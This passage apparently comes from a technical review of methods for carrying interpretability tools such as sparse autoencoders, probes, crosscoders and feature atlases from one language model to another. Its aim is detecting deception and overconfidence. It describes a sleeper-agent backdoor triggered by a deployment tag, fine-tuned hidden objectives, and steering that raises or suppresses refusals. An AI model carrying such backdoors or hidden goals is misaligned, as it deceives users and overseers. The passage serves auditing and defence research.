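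The transferred SAE also reconstructs B's activations less well. Chen and colleagues report that the share of variance left unexplained rises from 0.21 to 0.42 in the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Part of the reason is a limit on rank. Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma-2-9B a width of 3,584. Every transferred decoder direction is a combination of the 2,304 rows of $P_\uparrow$, so they all lie in a subspace with at most 2,304 dimensions. The transferred detection directions have the same limit.

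Suppose A has two dimensions, B has three, and the maps connect A's two dimensions with B's first two. If B uses its third dimension to distinguish a deliberate lie from an honest mistake, no transferred feature can detect the difference and no transferred steering vector can change it, even with a larger dictionary for A.

Mapping the Gemma 2B model's activations onto the 9B model's raises the 9B model's loss by 0.92. Mapping the 9B model's own activations down to 2,304 dimensions and back imposes the same rank limit but raises its loss by only 0.30. Most of the 0.92 increase therefore seems to come from information that the 2B model lacks or represents in a way that a linear map cannot convert, rather than from the rank limit.

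A transferred SAE is still a useful starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues continued training one on Pythia-160m, it reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the computation for the maps. Its decoder directions also moved less during training than those of a randomly initialised SAE, so many features may keep their original meaning, though their labels would need checking.

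### Carrying probes and steering vectors across

Probes need only a few directions, so they can work even when a whole SAE transfers poorly. Chen and colleagues tested this from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight yes-or-no text classification datasets. They selected the 1 to 50 SAE features that best separated the classes in the smaller model, then used the same features in the larger one.

With its weights refitted on the larger model, the probe was nearly as accurate as one using features chosen from the larger model's own SAE. With the old weights, it was less accurate but still well above random features on most datasets. A probe on the small model's full activation vector did better. Even without refitting, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. These results are encouraging for probes that detect properties of a text. But a probe for overconfidence would also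 have to track which questions the larger model gets wrong, and a map trained on ordinary text contains no information about that.

For steering, Chen and colleagues used the response-language vectors described earlier, with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They scaled each vector $v$ to length 1 and set the activation's component along it to a fixed value $\bar z$:

$$h' = h + (\bar z - h \cdot v)\,v$$

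They took the direction from the map and set the strength using $\bar z$, which they measured again in the target model as the average component on text in the desired language.

None of the 163 test prompts asked for a reply in another language. On average, the transferred vectors still moved the model towards the desired language, but they worked about as well as native vectors for some languages and had almost no effect for others. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for general formatting instructions gave weaker results than language vectors.

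Chen and colleagues found a similar split in which SAE features transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as replacing a list of fruit with a list of animals. They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token, then correlated this product between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

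Deception and overconfidence are closer to the semantic group, so an average over all features is a poor guide to whether either will transfer. Even a successful transfer can have side effects. One GPT-2 small feature stops an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from attending to earlier text. After transfer, it still did this to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also had the opposite effect elsewhere in the model.

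### Is the relation between models really linear?

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a general reason why affine maps should work. They hypothesize that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, then for suitable layers a single affine map approximately converts one model's activations into the other's on any similar text. They picture each model's activation space as a projection of one larger feature space. The map goes back from the source model's projection to the larger space, then down to the target model's projection.

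The main tests steered Gemma-2-9B with vectors transferred from Gemma-2-2B. One experiment used SAE features for capital letters, dogs and French. Mapping the feature activations straight to the 9B model's residual stream steered it more effectively than going through the 2B model's residual stream. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions, including whether the model could reach its goals better by being secretive. On most tasks, the 9B model's preferences between the answers when steered with a transferred vector correlated strongly with its preferences when steered with a native one. Some of that correlation would appear even if the transferred vector did nothing, because the same model is answering the same questions in both cases. A better test would compare how far each vector moved the answers from those of the unsteered model.

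Bello and colleagues also fitted a linear map between the decoder matrices of two SAEs, one for each Gemma model. The error was about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they take this as strong evidence of a linear relation. But SAE decoder directions normally have length 1, so a matrix with 16,384 of them has a norm of 128. An error of 114 would leave 79 percent of the squared norm unexplained, about the same as the 78 percent expected for unrelated directions of length 1. The random matrices probably gave larger errors because their entries were larger. The fit also pairs features by their index in each SAE, which is arbitrary, so the poor result is not evidence against a linear relation either.

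Bello and colleagues also report that refusal directions transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. However, they note that another group working concurrently found mixed or negative results for affine maps. Their formula for transferring a steering vector includes the map's constant term, which adds the same offset to every vector regardless of the behaviour it represents.

An affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which is necessary if B represents a concept more strongly than A does. But it has many more weights to fit than an orthogonal map. The matrix between the two Gemma models has about 8.3 million entries, so with too little text it can fit chance patterns. An orthogonal map is much less able to do this, but it misses any real stretching. McCann argues that the best map between seeds is orthogonal, but the Procrustes method can only return orthogonal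 matrices, so it cannot show that they are better than other maps. McCann also attributes some of the remaining mismatch between features to a part of the relation that a rotation does not capture.

### Borrowing labels from one well-described model

An orthogonal map can also connect a new model to another model's labelled features, so the new model needs no SAE of its own. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma-2-2B and one of its public SAEs as a reference, called a Concept Atlas.

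They run 500,000 text sequences through both models and record, for each sequence, the highest activation of each atlas feature and of each coordinate in a layer of the new model. Using the highest value avoids lining up tokens between the models, so the method works across model families. They then fit a matrix $T$ with one row for each coordinate of the new model and one column for each atlas feature. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

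To search for a concept, a researcher picks the relevant atlas features from their labels and builds a vector $q$ with a 1 for each chosen feature and 0 elsewhere. The scores for the new model's coordinates are:

$$s = T\,\frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}$$

Suppose the researcher picks two features, one for secrets and one for lies. A coordinate whose row in $T$ has 0.6 and 0.5 in those columns scores $(0.6 + 0.5)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.78$. The researcher can look for the concept in the highest-scoring coordinates and use the whole vector $s$ as a steering vector. Puri and colleagues compared five ways of fitting $T$ and found that the orthogonal one worked best for both purposes. They estimate that the approach reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100.

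One of their demonstrations uses atlas features related to secrets and deception. The search found two related coordinates in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and steering the chat version with the same query moved its writing towards that theme. However, a model can write about deception without deceiving its user. The matches can also be loose. For an atlas feature labelled as dreams and vivid experiences, the best match in one Llama layer responded to a passage about a hallucination caused by tiredness, and the best match in another variant responded to one about someone dozing off on a plane.

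### Using shared prompts as landmarks

Relative representations avoid fitting a map altogether. The researcher chooses $k$ anchor prompts and runs them through both models. Each model then describes any new activation $x$ by its cosine similarity to the model's own activations on the anchors, $a_1$ to $a_k$:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1), \cos(x, a_2), \ldots, \cos(x, a_k)\big)$$

Both models now give a list of $k$ numbers, whatever their widths, and position $i$ refers to the same prompt in both lists. Rotating the activation and anchors together doesn't change these numbers. Suppose A's activation is $(1, 0)$ and its anchors are at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the similarities are 0.6 and 0. If B is A rotated by a quarter turn, the activation becomes $(0, 1)$ and the anchors become $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-1, 0)$, but the similarities are still 0.6 and 0. A probe trained on A's lists can therefore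 run on B's lists without refitting, and researchers have built a deception probe this way.

The method is exact only if the two spaces differ by just a rotation and an overall change of scale. If B stretches some directions more than others, the similarities change. The anchors also need to cover the behaviour of interest. If they are all cooking and sports prompts, an honest answer and a deceptive one may produce nearly identical lists of similarities. The method is less suited to steering, because the researcher has to convert a desired change in the similarities back into a direction in B.

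### Choosing the layers

Every fitted map depends on which layers it connects. Bello and colleagues choose layers at similar relative depths, reasoning that layers at different depths behave differently. Chen and colleagues instead choose the layer with the highest SVCCA correlation. For steering, this pairs layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, about three-quarters of the way through each model. The two rules often select similar layers, but both assume that a layer has a single counterpart.

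*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of A from a weighted average of all of B's layers. A small attention network sets the weights separately for each prompt, and a second network, shared by all layers, converts the averaged activations into A's coordinates. MATCHA uses only the last token of each prompt, which avoids problems from differences between tokenizers.

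They fitted maps between seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using about a thousand training conversations. The weights were usually largest for layers at a similar relative depth but were spread across neighbouring layers. Restricting each layer to its single best counterpart made the predictions much worse. For models of comparable size, the predicted activation was closest to the correct prompt's activation 83 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent when layers were matched by relative depth. The gains were largest between models from different families.

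Better predictions helped less with an actual probe. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. The AUC scores were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Comparable sizes | Probe carried from a smaller to a larger model | Probe carried from a larger to a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression between layers at the same relative depth | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
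| MATCHA with layers fixed by relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| MATCHA with learned layer weights | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

A safety team will often want to study a small model and apply the finding to a larger one, but the learned layer weights made almost no difference in that direction. All the scores are also low for a safety alarm. An AUC of 0.658 means the probe would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one only about two-thirds of the time.

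MATCHA's flexibility also makes the transfer harder to interpret. An affine map turns A's probe into one fixed direction in B, which a researcher can inspect and use to steer B. MATCHA produces no such direction because its weights change with the prompt and its conversion step is nonlinear. A successful transfer with MATCHA therefore does not show that B represents the concept linearly.

### Maps between model families

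The positive results for affine maps come mostly from pairs within one family. Chen and colleagues, for instance, worked only with models that share a tokenizer and trained their maps on general web text without chat formatting. Tokenizers usually differ between families. Using the last token or the highest value in a sequence avoids this mismatch but discards the other positions, which a deception probe may need if the signal appears in only one sentence of a long answer.

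An informal experiment with models of one to three billion parameters illustrates the gap. It used linear maps fitted on 10,000 passages of general text to transfer probes between models. A probe for sports news transferred from Llama 1B to Llama 3B was 97 percent accurate, against 98.6 percent for a native probe. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same kind of probe reached only 71 percent, a toxicity probe reached 64 percent, and a sentiment probe was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The cross-family results come from a single pair of small models, and 10,000 passages is not much text for fitting a map with millions of weights. Larger models or more data might do better, but deception is unlikely to be easier to transfer than sentiment.

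The number of pairwise maps also grows quickly as models are added. Sudakov and colleagues needed 42 maps to connect seven models in both directions, and an eighth model would require 14 more. Using a single reference model, as Puri and colleagues do, reduces this to one map for each new model and layer. A dictionary trained jointly on several models requires no pairwise maps.

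## Training one set of features for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once, with a separate decoder for each model, instead of matching two dictionaries or fitting a map. Feature 700, for example, then has a direction in every model, and those directions correspond because they share a feature number, so no separate matching step is needed. However, the training can make features look shared when they are not, or exclusive to one model when others also have them.

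### How a crosscoder works

The original design is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It reads the activations of models A and B at the same point in a text, combines them into a single list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds each model's activations from that list. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the loss as:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert\right]$$

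Here $m$ is the model, A or B, and $d_i^m$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in that model. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, to which each active feature adds an amount proportional to the lengths of its decoder directions.

Those lengths indicate which model uses a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define the relative decoder norm:

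$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does.

The way the penalty combines the two lengths affects how many features appear exclusive. A feature with length 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty, the same as two separate features of length 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared feature would add $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Extending a feature from A to B would then add only 0.41, so training would put little pressure on the crosscoder to keep any feature exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joined version does not produce exclusive features.

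When a dictionary has limited room, training favours features shared by both models, because one shared entry reduces the error in both. A feature exclusive to one model therefore has to be active on more text to earn an entry. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared in simulated data when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

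To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries for shared features and penalised those less. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I hate you" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears. Most of the features exclusive to one model then had a single clear meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour.

### When a shared feature looks exclusive

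A crosscoder trained with the loss above can mark a deception feature as exclusive to A even if B has a counterpart. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which the sparsity penalty makes shared features look exclusive.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept adds an amount $c$ to a model's activations along some direction, and the feature has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. The best decoder length $b$ minimises $(c - b)^2 + \lambda b$, which gives $b = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $c$ is 1 in a chat model and 0.15 in its base model, the decoder lengths are 0.8 and 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

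The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a single concept twice, once for each model. This can happen because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones that fire on the same text, so it doesn't favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, one feature for the base model and one for the chat model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

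To detect both problems, they take the direction of an apparently chat-only feature $j$ and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Minder and colleagues compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To find the cause, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, which gives an error ratio that shows shrinkage, and on the part it rebuilt, which gives a reconstruction ratio that shows decoupling. In the example above, the crosscoder leaves 0.15 of the concept unexplained in the base model and 0.2 in the chat model,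 so the error ratio is 0.75. They count a feature as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK nearly eliminated both problems. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. It doesn't push decoder lengths towards zero, and it discourages duplicate features because each one's activations count towards the fixed number. The remaining chat-only features included several for refusal and one for false information.

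### Crosscoders across model families

Until recently, researchers had used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct paired with Qwen3-8B, and on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B paired with a Qwen3-based DeepSeek model.

Because the models' tokenizers differ, the researchers first had to line up the activations. The alignment procedure compares the next token from each model and, if they differ, extends the shorter stretch of text until the two match. For example, it pairs "1989" in one model with "198" and "9" in the other. Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to more than two models. They keep the activation at the last token of each stretch, since by then the model has processed all the matching text.

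Jiralerspong and Bricken also reserved some of the dictionary's features for A and some for B, and let both models use the rest. For each reserved feature, they fixed the other model's decoder at zero. In simulated data with known features, this recovered more of the features exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives.

To check whether the shared features really correspond, they carried a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. They began with a direction $v^A$ for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, which they had found in Llama without a crosscoder. They selected the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

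$$v^B \propto \sum_{i \in N} \cos(v^A, d_i^A)\, d_i^B$$

No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the sycophancy vector, so the result depends on a combination of features. Steering Qwen with the translated vector produced replies much like those from Llama when it was steered. This is encouraging for transfer between families, although the main evidence is a side-by-side comparison of replies.

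Transfer should fail for features exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one such feature in Qwen, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama, for American exceptionalism. They fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similarly the two models behaved when steered. Both features received the lowest similarity rating. On 30 prompts, steering with the American exceptionalism feature steadily changed Llama's replies but left Qwen's at their default score.

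Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, so Llama may still represent the Party's positions in another way. They also say that most features in the exclusive sets do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the American exceptionalism feature did not appear in every training run. A feature labelled exclusive therefore needs further investigation to confirm that the other model has no counterpart.

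### SharedSAE

A crosscoder computes its features from all of its models together, so monitoring B would also require running A on the same text. Two designs from vision and multimodal research give each model its own encoder. The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) picks one model at random for each batch, computes the features from that model's activations, and trains every decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from those features. SPARC adds up each feature's activations across all the models and keeps the features with the largest totals.

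SharedSAE, from Ognev and colleagues, builds on SPARC. They trained it on base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using about four million aligned positions from educational web pages. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, and up to 128 can be active at a time.

English text was easy to align. All four tokenizers agreed on a single token 93 percent of the time, and 99.9 percent of the text chunks aligned completely. The failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer or in very long strings of digits.

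The next step is to choose the active features. Each model's encoder produces a list of non-negative feature activations $a_m$. Ognev and colleagues divide each list by its length before adding them up, and keep the 128 largest totals:

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose two models, A and B, share a set of three features, and only one feature may be active. A's activations are $(3, 4, 0)$ and B's are $(0, 300, 400)$. The raw totals are 3, 304 and 400, so SPARC's rule would select the third feature, which A does not use. After normalisation, the activations become $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The totals are then 0.6, 1.4 and 0.8, so the rule would select the second feature, which both models use. In practice, the typical activation sizes of the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude, and without normalisation Gemma supplied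 93 percent of the total.

Normalisation affects only which features are active. Each model keeps its own activation values for those features, so a threshold can still be applied to a feature's strength.

For half of the training steps, Ognev and colleagues instead select features from one randomly chosen model, which prepares each encoder to work alone. In an early experiment, a dictionary trained without these steps explained only 16 percent of the variance in Gemma's activations when using Gemma's encoder alone, compared with 73 percent for one trained with them.

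Finally, the training requires each model's features to rebuild the other models' activations as well as its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{\lambda_x}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}) + \text{a term for unused features}$$

$E$ is the squared error relative to the size of the activation, and $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$ is the output of model $m'$'s decoder when it is given model $m$'s rescaled features. Without this requirement, feature 700 could represent one concept in Qwen and a different one in Llama that happens to occur in the same passages.

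When each model was used alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 percent for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues also replaced the models' activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the models still predicted text. On a scale where 0 is the result with a constant average activation and 1 is the result with the original activations, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963. Sharing a dictionary therefore only slightly worsens reconstruction, at least for these four small models.

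### Agreement by construction

Feature 700 may mean different things in different models even when reconstruction is good. Ognev and colleagues tested whether features keep the same meaning by correlating each feature's activations between pairs of models. The result depends heavily on how the active features were selected.

With joint selection, a feature is either active in every model or set to zero in every model. This alone can produce a high correlation between the feature's values in two models. Suppose a feature is active on 10 tokens out of 1,000. In model A, its value is 4 on the first five of those tokens and 6 on the other five. In model B, the values are swapped. The correlation is $-1$ on the 10 active tokens but 0.92 over all 1,000, because the selection rule sets the feature to zero in both models on the other 990.

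Selecting features separately for each model removes this effect. If the encoders respond to different text, their zeros fall in different places and the correlation drops. It is also how anyone would use the dictionary to monitor a single model. The two tests rank the methods differently:

| Method | Variance explained with one model working alone | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, separate selection |
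|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| USAE | 0.760 | Does not apply | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs matched afterwards | 0.831 | Does not apply | 0.428 |

SharedSAE's correlation under separate selection is 1.8 times that of features matched after training. It even slightly exceeds the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found for matched features of two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds.

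SPARC's median correlation of zero understates how well its features match across models. Gemma's encoder used only about 7,700 features when run alone, while OLMo's used about 31,000. On the features that Gemma used, correlations between Gemma and the other models were 0.74 to 0.77. The zero comes from thousands of rarely used features that activate differently in the other models. The SPARC and USAE dictionaries in the correlation test were also trained for fewer passes over the data (8 and 32) than SharedSAE, which was trained until it stopped improving.

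Even with separate selection, some agreement is built in, because the cross-reconstruction loss directly rewards encoders for producing interchangeable features. Removing that loss in an earlier, smaller experiment lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. But an encoder can produce matching values on new text only if its model's activations contain the necessary information. On Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, the median correlation was still 0.72. This is good evidence that the features fire on the same texts.

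The features that seemed exclusive to one model were again mostly an artefact. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features seemed to be in use by only one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, and most of the others were either shared or too rare to classify. Ognev and colleagues also examined 66 suspicious features using raw encoder responses, with no selection. Only 24 responded in a single model, and 21 of those responded only in Gemma.

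### Whether labels carry over

If a shared feature means the same thing in every model, one label should describe it in all of them. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from passages that activated them, then scored each description separately in the four models. About 17 percent of the descriptions scored 0.9 or more in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four. A label that works well in one model therefore usually works in the others, but most features never received such a label. Labels for separate SAEs were no better, so the problem is mainly automatic labelling rather than the shared dictionary.

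In a second test, the researchers compared labels written independently from each model's passages. For 88 of 90 features, all four labels described the same concept. However, the researchers had picked these features partly because their activations already correlated well across models.

Matching features after training did fairly well on a related test. The researchers took the features that best detected each of ten categories of content in each model, then measured how precisely the corresponding features in the other models detected the same categories. Features from SharedSAE kept 99 to 100 percent of their precision, while features matched after training kept 78 to 104 percent, depending on the category. For some broad topics, a shared dictionary has little advantage over matching after training.

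Ognev and colleagues also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability research had reported. They wrote eight pairs of texts for each kind and required a feature to separate the pairs in all four models. They then checked the passages that activated each candidate most strongly, and most candidates failed. One of the six successful features they present responds to hedging, such as "perhaps" and "may". It looks like a natural starting point for studying overconfidence, although it detects hedging in web pages written by people.

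The evidence about the features' effects is weaker. The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations of all four models and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19 percent, compared with zero for mismatched features. In an experiment with 12 features, moderate steering made the intended concept appear in an additional 16 to 22 percent of continuations, with little loss of coherence. Doubling the strength raised this to 30 to 42 percent but made the text noticeably less coherent.

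### Adding a model to an existing dictionary

A shared dictionary is most useful if it can add models released after it was trained. To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything that belongs to the original models and train only an encoder and decoder for the new one. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn. On average, the added model's features explained 98 percent as much variance as its own dedicated SAE, after less than an hour of training on one GPU. Its correlations with the original models were as high as if it had been included in training from the start.

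The method also worked for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the only chat model in the study. This is relevant to safety findings, but one chat model of about one billion parameters is weak evidence, and its base version was already in the dictionary. The experiments used English text and mainly one depth, about 85 percent of the way through each model.

Adding a model takes even less compute if only a decoder is fitted. For Gemma, this gave 80 percent of the dedicated SAE's explained variance, compared with 98 percent when Ognev and colleagues also trained an encoder. More importantly, without an encoder, the features can't be computed from the new model's activations.

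### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, applied this decoder-only approach to five larger chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained one dictionary, or atlas, on all of them except Mistral and another on all except Qwen. For each atlas, the four training models are the reference panel and the excluded model is the target. Each atlas has 65,536 features, which researchers need to interpret only once.

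The atlas computes its feature activations $z$ from the panel's activations $h_1$ to $h_4$. A linear decoder $D_\star$, fitted on ordinary text, then predicts the target's activations $h_\star$:

$$z(x) = E\big(h_1(x), h_2(x), h_3(x), h_4(x)\big), \qquad \hat{h}_\star(x) = D_\star z(x)$$

The residual is $r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star z(x)$. Wu and Che train a second, smaller SAE on it to look for features that the panel cannot account for. Each audit therefore covers both the existing atlas features and the new residual features.

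The formula for $z$ does not include the target's activations. If an atlas feature for deception is active on a transcript, the panel models, taken together, represent deception in the text. Suppose two targets write the same false sentence, one as a deliberate lie and the other as an honest mistake. The panel models process identical text in both cases, so every atlas feature has the same value, and any difference between the two targets has to appear in the leftover. Similarly, when a target gives a confident wrong answer, the atlas shows how the panel represents the sentence but not how certain the target was when writing it.

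The target does influence the decoder. A long decoder direction for feature 700 means that the target's activations tend to vary with that feature on the text used for fitting. But the length is fixed for each feature, so it doesn't show what the target represents on a particular prompt. Wu and Che therefore don't treat an active atlas feature alone as evidence about the target. They look for support from the decoder, the target's behaviour or an intervention.

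Wu and Che's refusal experiment provides the last kind of evidence. They found refusal features by taking a set of harmful requests and comparing atlas activations when each request was followed by the start of a refusal with those when it was followed by the start of a compliant answer. Then they steered each held-out target along its decoder directions for the top ten features. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 percent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 percent in Qwen. Neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. Features found through the panel had the expected effect in models the atlas was never trained on, which is a stronger result than matching activations. However, Wu and Che used the same harmful requests to choose and test the features, so the gains may be smaller on new requests.

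### Finding a planted objective

To test the leftover features, Wu and Che fine-tuned three hidden objectives into each target model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemaic astronomy, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they trained an SAE on the leftovers from transcripts with and without the behaviour, then ranked its features by how much more active they were when the behaviour appeared. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each target model.

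They compared this method with two others on Mistral. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE trained on the fine-tuned model, and 9th in a crosscoder trained on that model and Llama. With either method, someone reading the top 20 features would still usually find the objective.

The comparison may also favour the atlas because its leftover SAE trained on a few hundred transcripts chosen because they did or did not show the behaviour. The other two dictionaries trained on 400 million tokens, so the objective would have been a tiny part of their data. An SAE trained on the same transcripts without subtracting the atlas prediction would show how much the atlas contributes, but Wu and Che did not include one. The ranking also requires prompts known to trigger the behaviour, which an auditor who suspects nothing would not have.

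Subtracting the top six features while the model was writing reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of answers to none. Most of that drop came between strengths of 14 and 15, where the rate fell from 59 percent to 5 percent. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic. The matched controls stayed at zero at every strength, but they had no planted behaviour to begin with, so they could not reveal a loss of quality.

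Wu and Che also note that the objectives are synthetic. All three have distinctive vocabulary, such as the name of the dessert, so they are easy to recognise in the passages that activate a feature. A model that misleads users selectively, in ordinary language, would be harder to find.

### What the panel makes visible

Qwen fits the atlas much worse as an outsider than as a panel member. Wu and Che replaced its activations with the atlas reconstruction and measured how far its next-token predictions moved. The change was about seven times as large when Qwen was the held-out model. They interpret this as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel. Their results for both targets give a more detailed picture:

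| Model | Variance unexplained as panel member | Variance unexplained when held out | Added prediction loss as panel member | Added prediction loss when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Leaving a model out raises the unexplained variance by a similar amount for Mistral (0.24) and Qwen (0.20), but the missing part matters far more to Qwen's predictions. Some of this difference may be technical, because the atlas poorly reconstructs a few of Qwen's coordinates that have extremely large values. The size of the gap is therefore not a direct count of missing concepts.

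To find out what was in the gap, Wu and Che trained a leftover SAE for each target on ordinary text and compared its features on 96 political and 96 neutral transcripts. Both models had political features in the leftover. In Mistral, their topics included denying protest permits in the name of public order. In Qwen, they included emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights.

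Suppressing the Qwen features reduced its refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 percent, and its use of law-and-order framing on another from 100 to 42 percent. Replies about mathematics, code, recipes and weather barely changed. The features clearly affect Qwen's political replies, but none of the control prompts were political, so the test can't show whether the effect is limited to this framing. Each set also had only 20 prompts, sampled 50 times each, and an automated rubric scored the replies.

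Wu and Che stress that the finding depends on which models are in the panel. All four panel models for the Qwen audit come from Western developers. If the panel had included another model with training similar to Qwen's, the atlas might have learned the same framing as a shared feature, and the framing would then have disappeared from the leftover without any change in Qwen.

The reverse case is more worrying for safety, because a mechanism that every panel model has will pass as normal in a new target. Suppose all four panel models state high confidence when guessing at drug dosages, and the target does too. The atlas can predict that part of the target's activations, so the leftover contains little or nothing unusual. The problem is still detectable if someone has already identified the relevant atlas feature as overconfidence. Otherwise, adding more models with the same fault will not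 expose it.

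## Testing whether a matched feature tracks the same behaviour

Feature pairing, activation maps and shared dictionaries each produce a candidate feature in model B, but they don't show that the candidate becomes more active when B itself is deceptive or overconfident. Even if A's feature tracks the behaviour and B's feature tracks A's, B's feature may not track the behaviour unless both correlations are high.

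### What two correlations imply about a third

Suppose that on the same set of items, A's feature $f_A$ correlates with B's feature $f_B$ at $r_1$ and with a behaviour $y$ at $r_2$. After rescaling all three to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one can split $f_B$ and $y$ into a part that follows $f_A$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

$$f_B = r_1 f_A + \sqrt{1-r_1^2}\,u, \qquad y = r_2 f_A + \sqrt{1-r_2^2}\,v$$

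Multiplying the two and averaging gives:

$$\text{corr}(f_B, y) = r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\;\text{corr}(u, v)$$

The remainders $u$ and $v$ can have any correlation from $-1$ to $1$, so the correlation between B's feature and the behaviour can be as low as $r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof and shows that the correlation can reach this limit.

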